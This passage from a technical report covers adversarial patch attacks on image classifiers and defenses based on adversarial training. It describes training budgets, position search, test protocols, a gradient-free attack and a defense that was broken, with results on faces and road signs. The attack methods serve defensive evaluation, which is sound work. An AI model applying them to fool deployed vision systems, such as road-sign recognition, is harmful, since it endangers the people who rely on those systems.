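
Li and Ji also tested a simpler design in which the generator outputs a full-size array of pixel values instead of a small pattern that the program then shifts into place. In one comparison on faces, this cut the success rate from 46.3% to 24.9%. They suspect the larger array is harder to optimize. In the design they kept, the patches on faces often resembled eyes, noses or mouths and lay close to the real ones.

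### The speed of the generator and its price

In the timing test, a trained generator produced patches for all 470 face images in 2.8 seconds, or about six milliseconds per image. This was 39 times as fast as PGD without position search and 47 to 90 times as fast as ROA.

These times exclude training the generator, which took 30 epochs. With 3,178 training faces, that is about 95,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier, plus those through the generator. Attacking the 470 test faces with 50 steps of PGD takes 23,500 passes through the classifier. Counting classifier passes alone, the generator saves computation only if the attacker needs patches for more than about 1,900 images.

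Adversarial training attacks every image many times, which should suit the generator better. But the classifier's weights keep changing, and a generator trained against earlier weights soon produces weak patches. Li and Ji therefore alternate between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the classifier to lower it, starting from networks they have already trained separately. Generative adversarial networks are trained similarly, with one network learning to produce convincing fakes and another learning to detect them.

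The alternating training ran for 100 epochs on ImageNet, 1,000 on faces and 5,000 on traffic signs. If each epoch updates both networks once per image, the classifier's share of the work on traffic signs equals about 30,000 forward passes per training image. Rao and colleagues train for 200 epochs and attack half the images in each batch, which comes to about 18,000 forward passes per image with full search. On ImageNet, the same count for the alternating training is only about 600. The fast attack therefore does not always keep the total compute low, because the number of epochs matters as much as the time per patch.

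The generator also produces only one patch per image and, unlike an iterative attack, cannot improve it if it fails. A failure may mean that the classifier is robust, or that the generator has not yet adapted to the classifier's latest updates. A few steps of PGD with trial moves could start from the generator's output, which would combine a learned guess about position with pixels fitted to the individual image.

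### Newer attacks on classifiers

*InfraPatch*, the 2026 attack on infrared models described above, comes closest to a joint search among the newer methods. Hu and colleagues use the same loss to choose among five random positions and to optimize the pixels. Every trial starts from a greyscale copy of the image content under the patch, so no position gains an advantage from lucky random initial pixels.

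The procedure amounts to starting five runs and stopping all but one early. Five full runs of 300 steps would take 1,500 steps per image, while *InfraPatch* takes at most 340. However, it could discard a position where the patch starts slowly but would have done best after 300 steps. The patch no longer moves after the trials, so the attack does not explore nearby positions as Rao and colleagues do. Using patches of 50 × 50 pixels on 224 × 224 images, it made four classifiers label between 91% and 100% of the eligible images as "giraffe". Hu and colleagues did not use it for adversarial training. It would be slow for that, though a version with fewer steps seems feasible.

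Other recent work has gone back to choosing the position first. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, want patches that people do not notice, and they look for a region that matters to the classifier but where the eye tolerates large changes. They score each possible position by adding up, over the pixels under the patch,

`importance to the classifier / sensitivity of the eye`

The importance comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network to map which parts of an image support a given class. The sensitivity is low where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot, as in foliage or gravel. Dutta and Zhang place the patch at the highest-scoring position and then optimize its pixels there, with a penalty on visible change. Because the position depends partly on how well the patch blends in, an unrestricted patch might do more damage elsewhere. The training objective described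 here permits any colours inside the patch, so the penalty and the sensitivity map would only weaken the attack.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a gradient-free search over position, pixels and patch size for attacking object detectors, which locate and name objects in a picture. The search keeps a running estimate of which grid cells are promising, updates the pixels by testing random changes, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. A black-box attacker has to work without gradients, but a developer training a classifier can use them.

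## Setting up the training run

Before training starts, the developer has to set limits on the patch's size, shape, pixel range and position, because the attack searches only within those limits. The rest of the set-up determines how strong the attacks are and how many the classifier is trained on.

### Patch size

Rao and colleagues use square patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which cover 6.25% of a 32 × 32 image and contain 192 colour values. They picked this size by attacking an undefended classifier with patches of different widths. On CIFAR-10, the robust error rose with the width and levelled off at about 8 pixels. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of road-sign photographs in 43 classes, the error dipped slightly at 11 pixels, perhaps because such a large patch has few possible positions. If the patch must stay off the central 10 × 10 pixels, an 11 × 11 patch has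 only 84 positions, all at the edge of the image, and a 12 × 12 patch has none.

An undefended classifier is a limited guide, though, because the developer also needs to know how accurate a trained classifier is against patches larger than those it trained on. Wu and colleagues tested this on faces, training with rectangles of 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels, both about 10% of a 224 × 224 photograph. The trained models still had 97% accuracy against patches covering 15% of the image, but accuracy fell to 24% for one version and 44% for another when the patches covered 25%.

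Some of that fall is probably unavoidable, because a square patch covering 25% of the photograph is 112 pixels wide, half the width of the picture, and can hide both eyes and most of the nose. But the gap of 20 points between two models trained on nearly the same area suggests that robustness to patches much larger than those used in training depends partly on chance, so a developer who expects 25% patches should train on them.

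Training on a larger attack than the one expected may also help. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes an attack that replaces a limited number of pixels scattered over an image, and extends it to patches and other shapes. For scattered pixels on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest when the training attack could change six times as many pixels as the test attack. For patches, the larger training attack can use several patches of the original size or one larger patch. Several patches gave better results in *Sparse-PGD*, which makes sense if the test patches keep their original size, because the classifier trains on patches of that size in more places.

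### Shape and pixel range

Rao and colleagues train only on squares, while Wu and colleagues also use the 100 × 50 rectangle, which is wide enough to cover both eyes, as eyeglass frames do. A rectangle is a compromise between many real shapes, so the developer needs some evidence that training on it will carry over to those shapes.

*Sparse-PGD* shows that robustness to one arrangement of pixels doesn't fully transfer to another. Against a single 5 × 5 patch, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on scattered pixels had 26.7% robust accuracy, one trained on patches of that shape had 55.9%, and an undefended one had 1.7%. Training on scattered pixels therefore gave about half the gain of training on patches. The scattered attack changes 20 pixels at test time and the patch changes 25, so the difference comes mostly from how the pixels are arranged. A square is much more like a pair of glasses than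 like scattered pixels, so training on rectangles should usually lose less robustness against patches of other shapes.

Both groups allow patch pixels to take any colour that an image file can hold. Printers can't reproduce all of these colours, so the training attack is somewhat stronger than a real sticker, which seems better than making it weaker. A tighter limit might also matter less than expected. Li and Ji found that patches covering 5% or 10% of a face were almost as effective at 60% opacity as at full opacity. Pixel values should still stay between 0 and 1, because values outside that range describe colours that no camera could record.

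### Allowed positions

Rao and colleagues' rule for the centre leaves an 8 × 8 patch 336 of its 625 possible positions. With the image's rows and columns numbered from 0 to 31, the protected square occupies rows 11 to 20 and the same columns. The patch's top row can be anywhere from 0 to 24, and the patch reaches into the protected rows in the 17 of those 25 cases where its top row is from 4 to 20. The same holds for the columns. A patch overlaps the square only if it reaches into both the protected rows and the protected columns, which rules out 17 × 17 = 289 positions.

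Rao and colleagues have two reasons for the rule. First, adversarial training assumes that the original label is still correct after the patch is added. If the patch hides the frog in a photograph, no classifier could recognize the frog by looking at it, but training still penalizes a wrong answer. Second, the easiest way to lower the loss may then be to guess from the background, which could cause mistakes on ordinary images.

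The other reason is that accuracy dropped considerably when they left the rule out. This happened even in a classifier trained on patches with random colours and random positions, so hiding the object was enough to lower it. A developer can check for this problem by training with random patches first, which takes little more computation than ordinary training. If accuracy drops, the allowed positions or the patch size need to change before any optimized attack is run.

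Keeping the patch off the centre of the image is only a rough safeguard against hiding the object. The protected square contains 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels, while the object may be much larger or off to one side, and an 8 × 8 patch can easily cover a dog's head. Rao and colleagues also crop their training images at random, which can move the object away from the centre. The rule also leaves out realistic attacks, such as a sticker in the middle of a sign. Rao and colleagues keep the patch off the centre in their main tests too, so those tests do not measure how well the classifier would resist a patch there.

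Wu and colleagues allow the rectangle anywhere in the image, which suits the attacks they want to stop. Eyeglass frames lie across the middle of the face, and training only on patches around the border would include nothing similar. A person can usually recognize a face with 10% of the photograph hidden. Small traffic signs are riskier because a 7 × 7 rectangle covers only 4.8% of a 32 × 32 image but might hide the digit that separates one speed limit from another. Where a few pixels distinguish the classes, it would make sense to keep the rectangle off those pixels rather than off a fixed square in the center.

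### The number of attack steps

Each additional PGD step should make the training patches a little stronger, but it also makes the run longer. Wu and colleagues tried different numbers of steps and found that more steps did not steadily improve the trained model on stop signs.

The test set had only 40 stop signs, so this comparison could hardly have shown a small benefit. Each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. If a model classifies 36 of the 40 correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 96%. Two models whose scores differ by two or three signs may be equally good.

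Adversarial training can fail if each training attack uses far too few steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on attacks that replace scattered pixels. Robust accuracy against a strong combination of attacks was 36.2% with 20 steps per training attack and 0.0% with one. When training also penalized differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, robust accuracy was higher but still fell from 61.7% to 31.0%.

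Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the one-step attack's poor choice of positions. With faint changes, one-step training is known to fail because the attack makes changes of the wrong size, and reducing them can reveal successful attacks that training missed. To check for this, they kept the pixels chosen by the one-step attack and scaled the changes down by various amounts. The classifier's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, whereas the strong attack, which changed very different pixels, reduced it to zero. The one-step attack had therefore chosen the wrong pixels, and adjusting their colours would not have helped.

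A patch is easier to place than 20 separate pixels because the whole block moves together, and Rao and colleagues use 25 steps rather than one. Even so, the result is a reason not to shorten a position search too much to save computation. In *Sparse-PGD*, an attack that is still failing normally moves its pixels to new random places once their positions have not changed for three steps. In training, where the attack has only 20 steps, waiting ten steps gave better robustness, evidently because more frequent moves left too little time to improve the pixels in any one place.

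Zhong and colleagues also explain why attacks of this kind make training unstable. Let g(w) be the gradient of the loss on the attacked image with respect to the weights, and let δ1 and δ2 be the worst changes to the image for two sets of weights, w1 and w2. If the network's outputs and their gradients change smoothly, then

`‖g(w1) - g(w2)‖ ≤ A * ‖w1 - w2‖ + B * ‖δ1 - δ2‖ + C`

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. When the weights change very little, the first term on the right almost vanishes. The second may not, because a tiny change in the weights can make a different attack the worst one. The gradient can then jump, and the weight update based on the old gradient may do harm.

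The size of the possible jump depends on the threat model. Suppose ‖δ1 − δ2‖ is the Euclidean distance between two attacks. For a 32 × 32 colour image and faint changes of up to 8 brightness levels, two attacks can be at most about 3.5 apart. If an 8 × 8 patch jumps to a separate part of the image, up to 384 values can differ by as much as 1, and the distance can reach 19.6. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that patch training must be rough, but it suggests watching the training curves more closely than for faint changes.

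### Three ways to train

Wu and colleagues' method, defense against occlusion attacks (DOA), starts with a classifier that already works on clean images and fine-tunes it on rectangular occlusion attacks for five epochs (passes through the training set). Rao and colleagues' method, adversarial patch training, starts from random weights and takes 200 epochs. Li and Ji's generative method alternates between training a classifier and training a patch generator.

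| | DOA | Adversarial patch training | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trained classifier | Random weights | Trained classifier and trained generator |
| Patch in training | Rectangle covering about 10% of a face | 8 × 8 square on a 32 × 32 image | 70 × 70 square on faces and ImageNet, 7 × 7 on signs |
| Protected centre | No | Yes, 10 × 10 pixels | No |
| Choice of position | Grey rectangle, before PGD | Small moves during PGD | Output of the generator |
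| Epochs | 5 | 200 | 100 to 5,000 |

For each batch, the DOA program runs the rectangular occlusion attack against the current weights and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Five epochs can be enough because the classifier already recognizes the objects and only has to learn to do so despite the rectangle. Fine-tuning also makes sense when training data are scarce, because starting from random weights would discard what the network has already learned. Li and Ji's version of the face experiment has 3,178 training photographs of ten people, and its network had previously been trained on 2.6 million face photographs.

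Adversarial patch training uses larger datasets and a small network, ResNet-20, which makes training from scratch practical. Its steps for each batch are:

1. Draw 100 training images and apply the usual random changes, such as cropping. On CIFAR-10 these include mirror images, but not on traffic signs, where a mirrored arrow would point the wrong way.
2. Leave 50 images clean. Attack each of the other 50 once, with 25 pixel steps and a new random starting position.
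3. Take one gradient step on the weights, using the clean and the patched images together.

The attack should come after cropping and mirroring, as it does here, so that the patch is fitted to the image the network receives. Cropping or mirroring the image afterwards could move the patch away from the position the search chose or cut part of it off.

Rao and colleagues leave half of each batch clean, citing earlier work on faint changes to images. In that work, mixed batches gave better accuracy on clean images than batches of attacked images alone, though still worse than ordinary training. With patches, Rao and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training. Mixed batches also take half as much computation for attacks as fully attacked ones.

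The program starts with a learning rate of 0.075 and multiplies it by 0.95 after every epoch. The commands Rao and colleagues published for their different models differ only in how the attack places and optimizes the patch, so it is easy to train one model with a position search and one without, then compare them.

Li and Ji's program updates the generator and the classifier in turn, on batches of 32 images. Both networks need to be trained beforehand, because an untrained generator would produce harmless patches and the classifier would learn little from them. They also have to stay roughly matched during the run. If the generator falls behind, the classifier's training loss will be low because the attacks are weak, even if the classifier has not become more robust.

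An earlier defense, *Vax-a-Net* (2020), also trains a generator alongside a classifier that already works. It uses a generator because existing attacks could take several minutes to make one patch, too long to repeat at every training step. The generator takes random numbers and a target class as input, but not the image, and returns a 64 × 64 patch meant to produce that class, much like the toaster sticker. The classifier is therefore trained on a variety of patches for each target, but none that exploits the weak spots of a particular image.

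The generative method's training schedules seem suspiciously long. Li and Ji start the learning rate at 0.0001 for faces and signs and "drop the learning rate by 0.2 every 50 epochs". If that means multiplying it by 0.2, as it usually does, the rate after 500 epochs is nearly ten million times smaller than at the start. The remaining 4,500 epochs on traffic signs would hardly change the weights. Anyone repeating the experiment could probably stop much earlier, or may want to check how the program changes the learning rate.

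### The training budget

On CIFAR-10, adversarial patch training attacks 25,000 of the 50,000 training images in each epoch. The number of gradient steps on patches is therefore

`25,000 images * 200 epochs * 25 steps = 125,000,000`

and each of them takes a forward and a backward pass. Full position search tests four moves per step, which adds another 500 million forward passes. Random search adds 125 million. On the 35,600 training images from GTSRB, the same recipe takes 89 million gradient steps and, with full search, 356 million extra forward passes.

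Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs processes each image once per epoch, so it needs 10 million forward passes and 10 million backward passes. The totals below count each backward pass as two forward passes.

| Training | Total, in millions of forward passes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 1 |
| Patches without position search | 405 | 13.5 |
| Patches with random search | 530 | 17.7 |
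| Patches with full search | 905 | 30.2 |

Optimizing the patches without a search adds 375 million forward passes to ordinary training. A full search adds another 500 million, which more than doubles the total. Rao and colleagues also compared models whose training attacks used equal numbers of forward passes, which is relevant to whether the search is worth the extra computation.

The number of epochs is the easiest thing to cut. By epoch 100 the learning rate has dropped from 0.075 to about 0.0004, so the second half of the run takes half of the computation but contributes only 0.6% of the sum of the learning rates. Small updates at the end of a run can still improve a network noticeably, so stopping at epoch 100 might reduce accuracy. Decaying the learning rate faster over fewer epochs seems worth trying on a small scale before committing to the full 200.

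Five epochs of DOA on the 3,178 training faces take 15,890 attacks. At 30 PGD steps per attack, these require about 480,000 gradient steps, while the exhaustive search for patch positions at stride 5 requires 15.3 million forward passes with grey rectangles. These counts are far smaller than for CIFAR-10, but each face photograph has 49 times as many pixels and passes through a larger network. At the speeds Li and Ji measured for attacks with 50 steps, the attacks would take about two hours and 20 minutes in total, or an hour and a quarter with gradient-based search.

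### Signs that a run has gone wrong

The first measure to watch is clean accuracy on held-out images, which the program should record after every epoch. Patch training did not reduce clean accuracy in Rao and colleagues' experiments, so accuracy clearly below that of an ordinarily trained model suggests a mistake in the set-up. The patch may be too large or may be covering the object.

In the failed runs of Zhong and colleagues, clean accuracy swung up and down throughout training. Enlarging the one-step training attack, which had seemed likely to compensate for poor positions, reduced clean accuracy from 77.5% when the attack could change 20 pixels to 70.2% with 40 pixels and 32.5% with 120. Robust accuracy was zero in all three cases. They got better results by smoothing the loss. They replaced the usual training target of 100% for the true class with a softer one and added the penalty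 on differences between clean and attacked outputs.

The warning is even clearer in the training log of the 20-pixel run, where the classifier was right on 90.4% of the images with the one-step attack and only 77.5% of the clean ones. An attack should make images harder to classify, so higher accuracy on attacked images means that the classifier has learned to exploit some regularity in the attack. Anyone who looked only at accuracy on the training attack would have thought this classifier was extremely robust.

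It also helps to save a few dozen patched images at intervals during the run and check whether a person could still name the object in each. Early images are not enough, since the positions the attack selects may change. In *Sparse-PGD*, changes made to attack an adversarially trained classifier fell mostly on the foreground object, more so than those made to attack an undefended one. If patches follow the same pattern, they will tend to move onto the object as the classifier improves. Without a protected region, a run that begins with patches in harmless positions may end with patches that hide the object.

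A classifier can also become robust only to the exact patches it trained on. Rao and colleagues trained one model with every patch at row 3 and column 3, next to the upper left corner of the protected square. On GTSRB, its robust error was 3.0% against patches in that position and 85.6% against patches at random positions, not much better than the 95.4% of an undefended model. The training loss would not have shown this, because the training attack always used the same position. The face models that did well against 15% patches and badly against 25% patches had a similar weakness to changes in patch size.

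A small separate test during the run can catch both problems. For example, the developer can attack 200 held-out images every ten epochs, using 100 steps with full search and varying the patch's size and starting position. Twenty such tests take about 2.8 million forward passes, or 0.3% of the budget for full search on CIFAR-10. They are too small to measure robustness precisely, but a model like the one trained at a fixed position would fail the first test.

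## Testing the trained classifier

The small tests during training can catch a badly wrong model, but they are too weak to measure how robust a good one is. When an attack fails, either no successful patch exists or the search stopped before finding one, and the robust error is the same in both cases. The practical way to tell the cases apart is to make the attack stronger and see whether the error rises.

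### Longer attacks and more restarts

Rao and colleagues tested the trained classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with patches that stayed at a random position while PGD changed their pixels. The table gives the robust error in percent.

| Training | 10 steps, 3 runs | 100 steps, 3 runs | 1,000 steps, 3 runs | 100 steps, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
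| Patches with random colours | 54.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Optimized patches, one fixed position | 31.2 | 43.3 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Optimized patches, random positions | 16.4 | 18.1 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

In the bottom row, the error rose by only 1.7 points between 10 and 100 steps, but then reached 37.9% at 500 steps and 57.2% at 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 steps could easily have concluded that the attack had found nearly all the errors it could. The error was still climbing steeply at 1,000 steps, so a longer attack would probably have found more.

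This classifier had trained on patches from 25-step runs, so weaknesses that take hundreds of steps to find may never have come up in training. A long run also has more chances to succeed by luck, because PGD with a fixed step size jumps around near a maximum instead of settling on it, and the attack keeps the best patch it finds.

The attacks in the last two columns both use 3,000 gradient steps per image. Three long runs did far better than 30 short ones against the model trained at random positions but slightly worse against the model trained on random colours, so a good test needs both long and short runs.

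Rao and colleagues trained their most robust CIFAR-10 model with full position search. Its robust error was 24.4% under a light attack with search (three runs of 50 steps) and 45.1% under a much heavier attack (three runs of 1,000 steps and 30 runs of 100 steps). The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 48%, based on 1,000 images.

The light attack also hid most of the difference between defenses. The model trained at random positions had an error of 25.7% under the light attack, almost the same as the best model's, but the gap was 18 points under the heavy attack.

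### The worst case for each image

The heavy test counts an image as misclassified if any of the 33 runs succeeds. This is the right score because an attacker needs only one patch that works. Averaging over runs would understate the danger, because restarts can turn a small chance of success per run into near certainty.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends taking the worst case for each image rather than reporting the single attack with the highest overall error, but adds that the two figures are often close in practice. They were not close for the model trained at one fixed position, where the error was 73.9% under the long runs, 71.2% under the short runs, and 82.1% under the two combined. If the combined figure comes from the same runs, the model misclassified about 82 of the 1,000 images under the short runs but not the long ones.

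Defenses with similar average scores can differ much more in their lowest scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 11 defenses for object detectors. For detecting people under attack, NutNet averaged 76.5 out of 100 and PAD averaged 76.1, but their lowest scores were 55.8 and 41.0.

An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same patched image, so a success on the 33rd attempt is as valid as one on the first. A classifier that uses random numbers can misclassify an image by chance. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined one that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted them again. For such a classifier, the tester should submit each successful patch several times.

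### A test protocol

A developer who has trained a classifier on patches could test it as follows:

1. Fix the patch size, the allowed positions and the allowed pixel values. Take about 1,000 images that played no part in training and record which ones the classifier gets wrong without a patch.
2. Paste in patches with random colours at random positions. This takes few forward passes and shows how much of the error comes merely from hiding part of the image.
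3. Compute a patch for each image with PGD and full position search, even if training used no search.
4. Increase the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, at least tenfold each, and continue if the error is still rising.
5. Repeat the attack with other step sizes and starting patches, such as plain grey, blocks of pure colour, the original pixels, or a patch that worked on another image.
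6. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
7. Count an image as robust only if the classifier was right every time.

Position search matters most when the rest of the attack is weak. Against the model trained at random positions, adding full search raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7% in the light test of Rao and colleagues, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% in the heavy one. Restarts at random positions evidently provided much of the same benefit. Since few testers can be sure they have used enough restarts, it is safer to include the search.

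Image-specific patches matter more in testing than universal ones. When Rao and colleagues attacked their best model with universal patches aimed at one class, its robust error was 9.1%, compared with 8.8% error on clean images. Image-specific patches raised it to 45.1%. Testing with universal patches alone would have made the model look almost perfectly robust. Starting patches warrant a separate step because training on universal patches can fail against attacks that start from different patches, as the ImageNet results below show.

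Some results are a reason to check the attack for mistakes. More attack steps should do at least as much damage as fewer, but *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes an evaluation of a defense called Sabre in which accuracy was higher after 100 PGD steps than after a one-step attack. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defense.

Another useful test is an attack that should always succeed. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when every pixel could change by half the brightness range. That is enough to turn any picture into the same plain grey, so the attack must have been faulty. The equivalent test for patches removes the protected centre and enlarges the patch until it covers the whole image. If the robust error does not then approach 100%, the attack isn't working.

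The heavy attack takes 6,000 steps per image. With full search, that is equivalent to 42,000 forward passes per image, or 42 million for 1,000 images. This is about 5% of the computation for adversarial patch training with full search, and less if the program stops attacking an image once a patch succeeds.

### An attack without gradients

PGD can fail because the gradients are uninformative rather than because the classifier is robust. In one defense, each layer of the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switched neurons on and off and made the loss change abruptly. When adversarially trained on faint changes, this network had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image, which reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

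Adversarial patch training adds no component of this kind, so the risk is smaller, but a gradient-free attack is a cheap check. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, developed one that searches over position and pixels at random. It needs only the classifier's scores for each class, and tries to reduce

`margin = score of the true class - highest score of any other class`

A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. For one image, the attack works like this:

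1. Start with a black patch and cover it with 1,000 squares of random size and position, each in a random pure colour (every channel either 0 or 1).
2. Propose a random change. Four times out of five, recolour a small square inside the patch. The fifth time, leave the pixels alone and move the whole patch.
3. Run one forward pass. Keep the change if the margin is smaller, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the margin is negative or the allowed number of forward passes runs out.

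The changes get smaller as the attack goes on. At iteration i of N, the patch can move in each direction by up to

`h = 0.75 * image width * (1 - i/N)`

On a 224 × 224 image, the patch's jump length is 168 pixels at the start and 84 halfway through. Long early jumps let the patch leave a poor region that it could not escape by moving a few pixels at a time. In a 20 × 20 patch, the recoloured squares shrink from about 13 pixels wide to a single pixel, and the last changes alter only one colour channel.

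Croce and colleagues compared this attack with a version of Rao and colleagues' attack that had to estimate its gradients. The estimate comes from adding random noise s to the patch, subtracting the same noise, and comparing the losses:

`gradient ≈ (L(patch + c * s) - L(patch - c * s)) / (2c) * s`

where c is a small constant. Five such pairs take ten forward passes, and testing one random move takes another, so a limit of 10,000 passes allows about 900 steps. The attacks used 20 × 20 patches, which cover 0.8% of the image, on 500 ImageNet images and two undefended networks.

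| Attack | Success rate on VGG | Success rate on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Location-optimized patches, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% |
| Sparse-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Location-optimized patches, true gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% |

*Sparse-RS*, which uses random search, was much better than Rao and colleagues' attack when neither had gradients, but Rao and colleagues' attack was the strongest when it could use them. A developer has access to the classifier's gradients, so *Sparse-RS* should supplement Rao and colleagues' attack rather than replace it.

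These networks had no defense, and the attacks could rank differently against an adversarially trained one. When Croce and colleagues attacked such a network on CIFAR-10 by changing 24 scattered pixels, random search gave a robust error of 85.7%, compared with 68.7% for a PGD attack with true gradients. Scattered pixels are harder to place than a single block, so random search may have a smaller advantage for patches. On the small images in this report, the attack would also have to reject moves into the protected centre.

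### A defense that failed

The sparse Fourier transform defense shows why the attack has to target the whole system. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) relies on the fact that a few frequency patterns capture most of a natural image, which is also why JPEG compression works. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the k strongest frequency patterns in the image and estimating the t pixel values that fit those patterns worst. It treats those pixel values as corruption, rebuilds the image from the frequency patterns, and passes the result to the classifier.

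In the first tests with patches, on 700 ImageNet images, a toaster patch cut accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and a version of the defense that searches for the corrupted block raised it to 59.7%. But the patch had been designed to fool ordinary classifiers, without accounting for the defense. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that existing attacks were not designed to get around their method. They thought an attack that did so would be difficult because the method was not differentiable.

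Tramèr and colleagues found that the image repair was differentiable after all. They treated the repair and the classifier as one function and applied an existing attack that changes scattered pixels. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, almost the same as the 15 reported for an undefended model.

Rao and colleagues then tested the defense against location-optimized patches. They trained a classifier on repaired images and set t to 192, the number of colour values in an 8 × 8 patch, so the defense had the correct patch size. The classifier's robust error on CIFAR-10 was 96.7%, compared with 90.6% for a version that repaired the image in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. On traffic signs, the error was 90.2% for the first version and 79.6% for the block version.

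More recently, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed for a particular defense could still get past many of the detector defenses in their benchmark, and that earlier evaluations had used inconsistent attacks, settings and patch positions. An adversarially trained classifier is simpler to test because it has no separate repair or detection step to circumvent, so running PGD on the classifier attacks the whole defense.

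### What the position heatmaps show

Maps of final patch positions show where a classifier is still vulnerable, which an error rate does not. Rao and colleagues plotted these positions for all 1,000 runs and separately for the successful ones. Patches succeeded in nearly all the allowed positions against the undefended model and the model trained on random colours. Against the adversarially trained models, successful patches were confined to a few places, and none of the 1,000 runs succeeded against the model trained with full search.

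The maps support the claim that training shrinks the vulnerable area, but they are weak evidence that any position is safe. Each run had only ten steps. If none of 1,000 independent runs succeeds, the chance of success per run is probably below 0.3%, but this bound applies only to ten-step runs. The model trained at random positions looked fairly robust after ten steps too, but its error more than tripled when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. The map with no successes also evidently covers only one image, since even the light attack made the same model misclassify 24.4% of the test images.

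Because the search can get stuck, a dark spot on the map of all runs may not mark a dangerous position for a patch. The success rate of the runs that ended at each position would be more informative. Running PGD at every allowed position, as suggested earlier, and plotting the final loss would be better still.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* comes closer to such a map, though its patches have fixed pixels. A 50 × 50 pixel patch fooled an undefended network on 39% of ImageNet images when placed at random, but for 84% of images at least one of the tested positions worked. A map of average success at each position would miss much of this vulnerability, because the positions that work differ from image to image.

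### What a passed test leaves unproved

A classifier that withstands many attacks may still fail against a better one. One defense against patches, called SAC, looks for a patch in the image and removes it. In tests by Dutta and Zhang, four earlier attacks succeeded against SAC at most 11.6% of the time, while their own barely visible patches succeeded every time. They had computed these patches beforehand against the undefended network, without adapting them to SAC. The earlier attacks failed apparently because they all produced conspicuous patches.

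Passing a test is also evidence of robustness only under the threat model tested, not against larger patches, two patches at once or a patch in the centre. Digital tests don't measure how often a printed patch would work. *AdvScene* finds that a patch's success varies widely in reconstructed real scenes, and that tests on single images miss this variation. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, the attacks weakened with distance and were strongest when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on.

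Certified robust accuracy is a stronger claim, because it rests on proof rather than on failed attacks. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the measured one:

`certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried`

One way to get such a proof is interval bound propagation. For a given patch position, the program lets every pixel in the patch range from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can change the answer. The program repeats this calculation for all 336 positions, so position is less of a problem for a proof than for an attack, which has to search for a position and could get stuck.

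The calculated ranges grow from layer to layer and soon include values that no real patch could produce, so many safe images fail the check. Rao and colleagues considered the certified accuracy available in 2020 too low for most practical uses, even for patches of 2 × 2 or 5 × 5 pixels.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that give an image several labels. Its lower bound can be pessimistic for a different reason. The method finds the patch position that could cause the most missed labels and, separately, the one that could cause the most false labels. These positions may differ, so the bound can include more damage than any single patch could do.

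## Robustness gained on faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10

The main results on these datasets date from 2019 to 2021 and show that the training can improve robustness. However, they come from small test sets, mostly small networks and purely digital patches, so they are at best a rough guide to how well a current classifier would perform against a printed sticker.

### Stickers on stop signs

Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on photographs of American road signs from the LISA dataset. They kept the 16 kinds of sign with the best pictures, leaving 3,509 training images and 1,148 validation images. They then attacked the 40 stop signs in the validation set. The attacker could change only the pixels inside a fixed set of small rectangles, laid out like the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and optimized the colours of those pixels for up to 1,000 steps.

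A classifier trained using DOA with a 7 × 7 rectangle, exhaustive search and 30 PGD steps was 90.5% accurate under the full attack, compared with 25% for the undefended classifier. DOA never trains on this arrangement of stickers, so robustness to one rectangle carried over to several smaller ones. Wu and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, and measured 62.5% accuracy.

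The 90.5% is presumably an average over several runs, since it does not correspond to a whole number of signs out of 40. It is also the best result among 16 versions of DOA, which combined two rectangle shapes, two position searches and four numbers of PGD steps. Accuracy across the 16 ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with a median of 81.5%. Wu and colleagues chose the best version on the same 40 signs they used to report its accuracy, which tends to inflate the winning score. A figure near 80% is probably a fairer estimate of DOA's accuracy here, and is still more than three times the undefended accuracy.

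Another attack on the signs used universal patches aimed at one class, computed from 15 images, one for each of the other classes. A patch covering 10% of the image reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 58.6%, while eight versions of DOA scored between 76.0% and 90.4%. The lowest-scoring version had been the second best of all 16 against stickers, so the sticker ranking, which is based on 40 stop signs, is a poor guide to which version to use.

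### Ten faces

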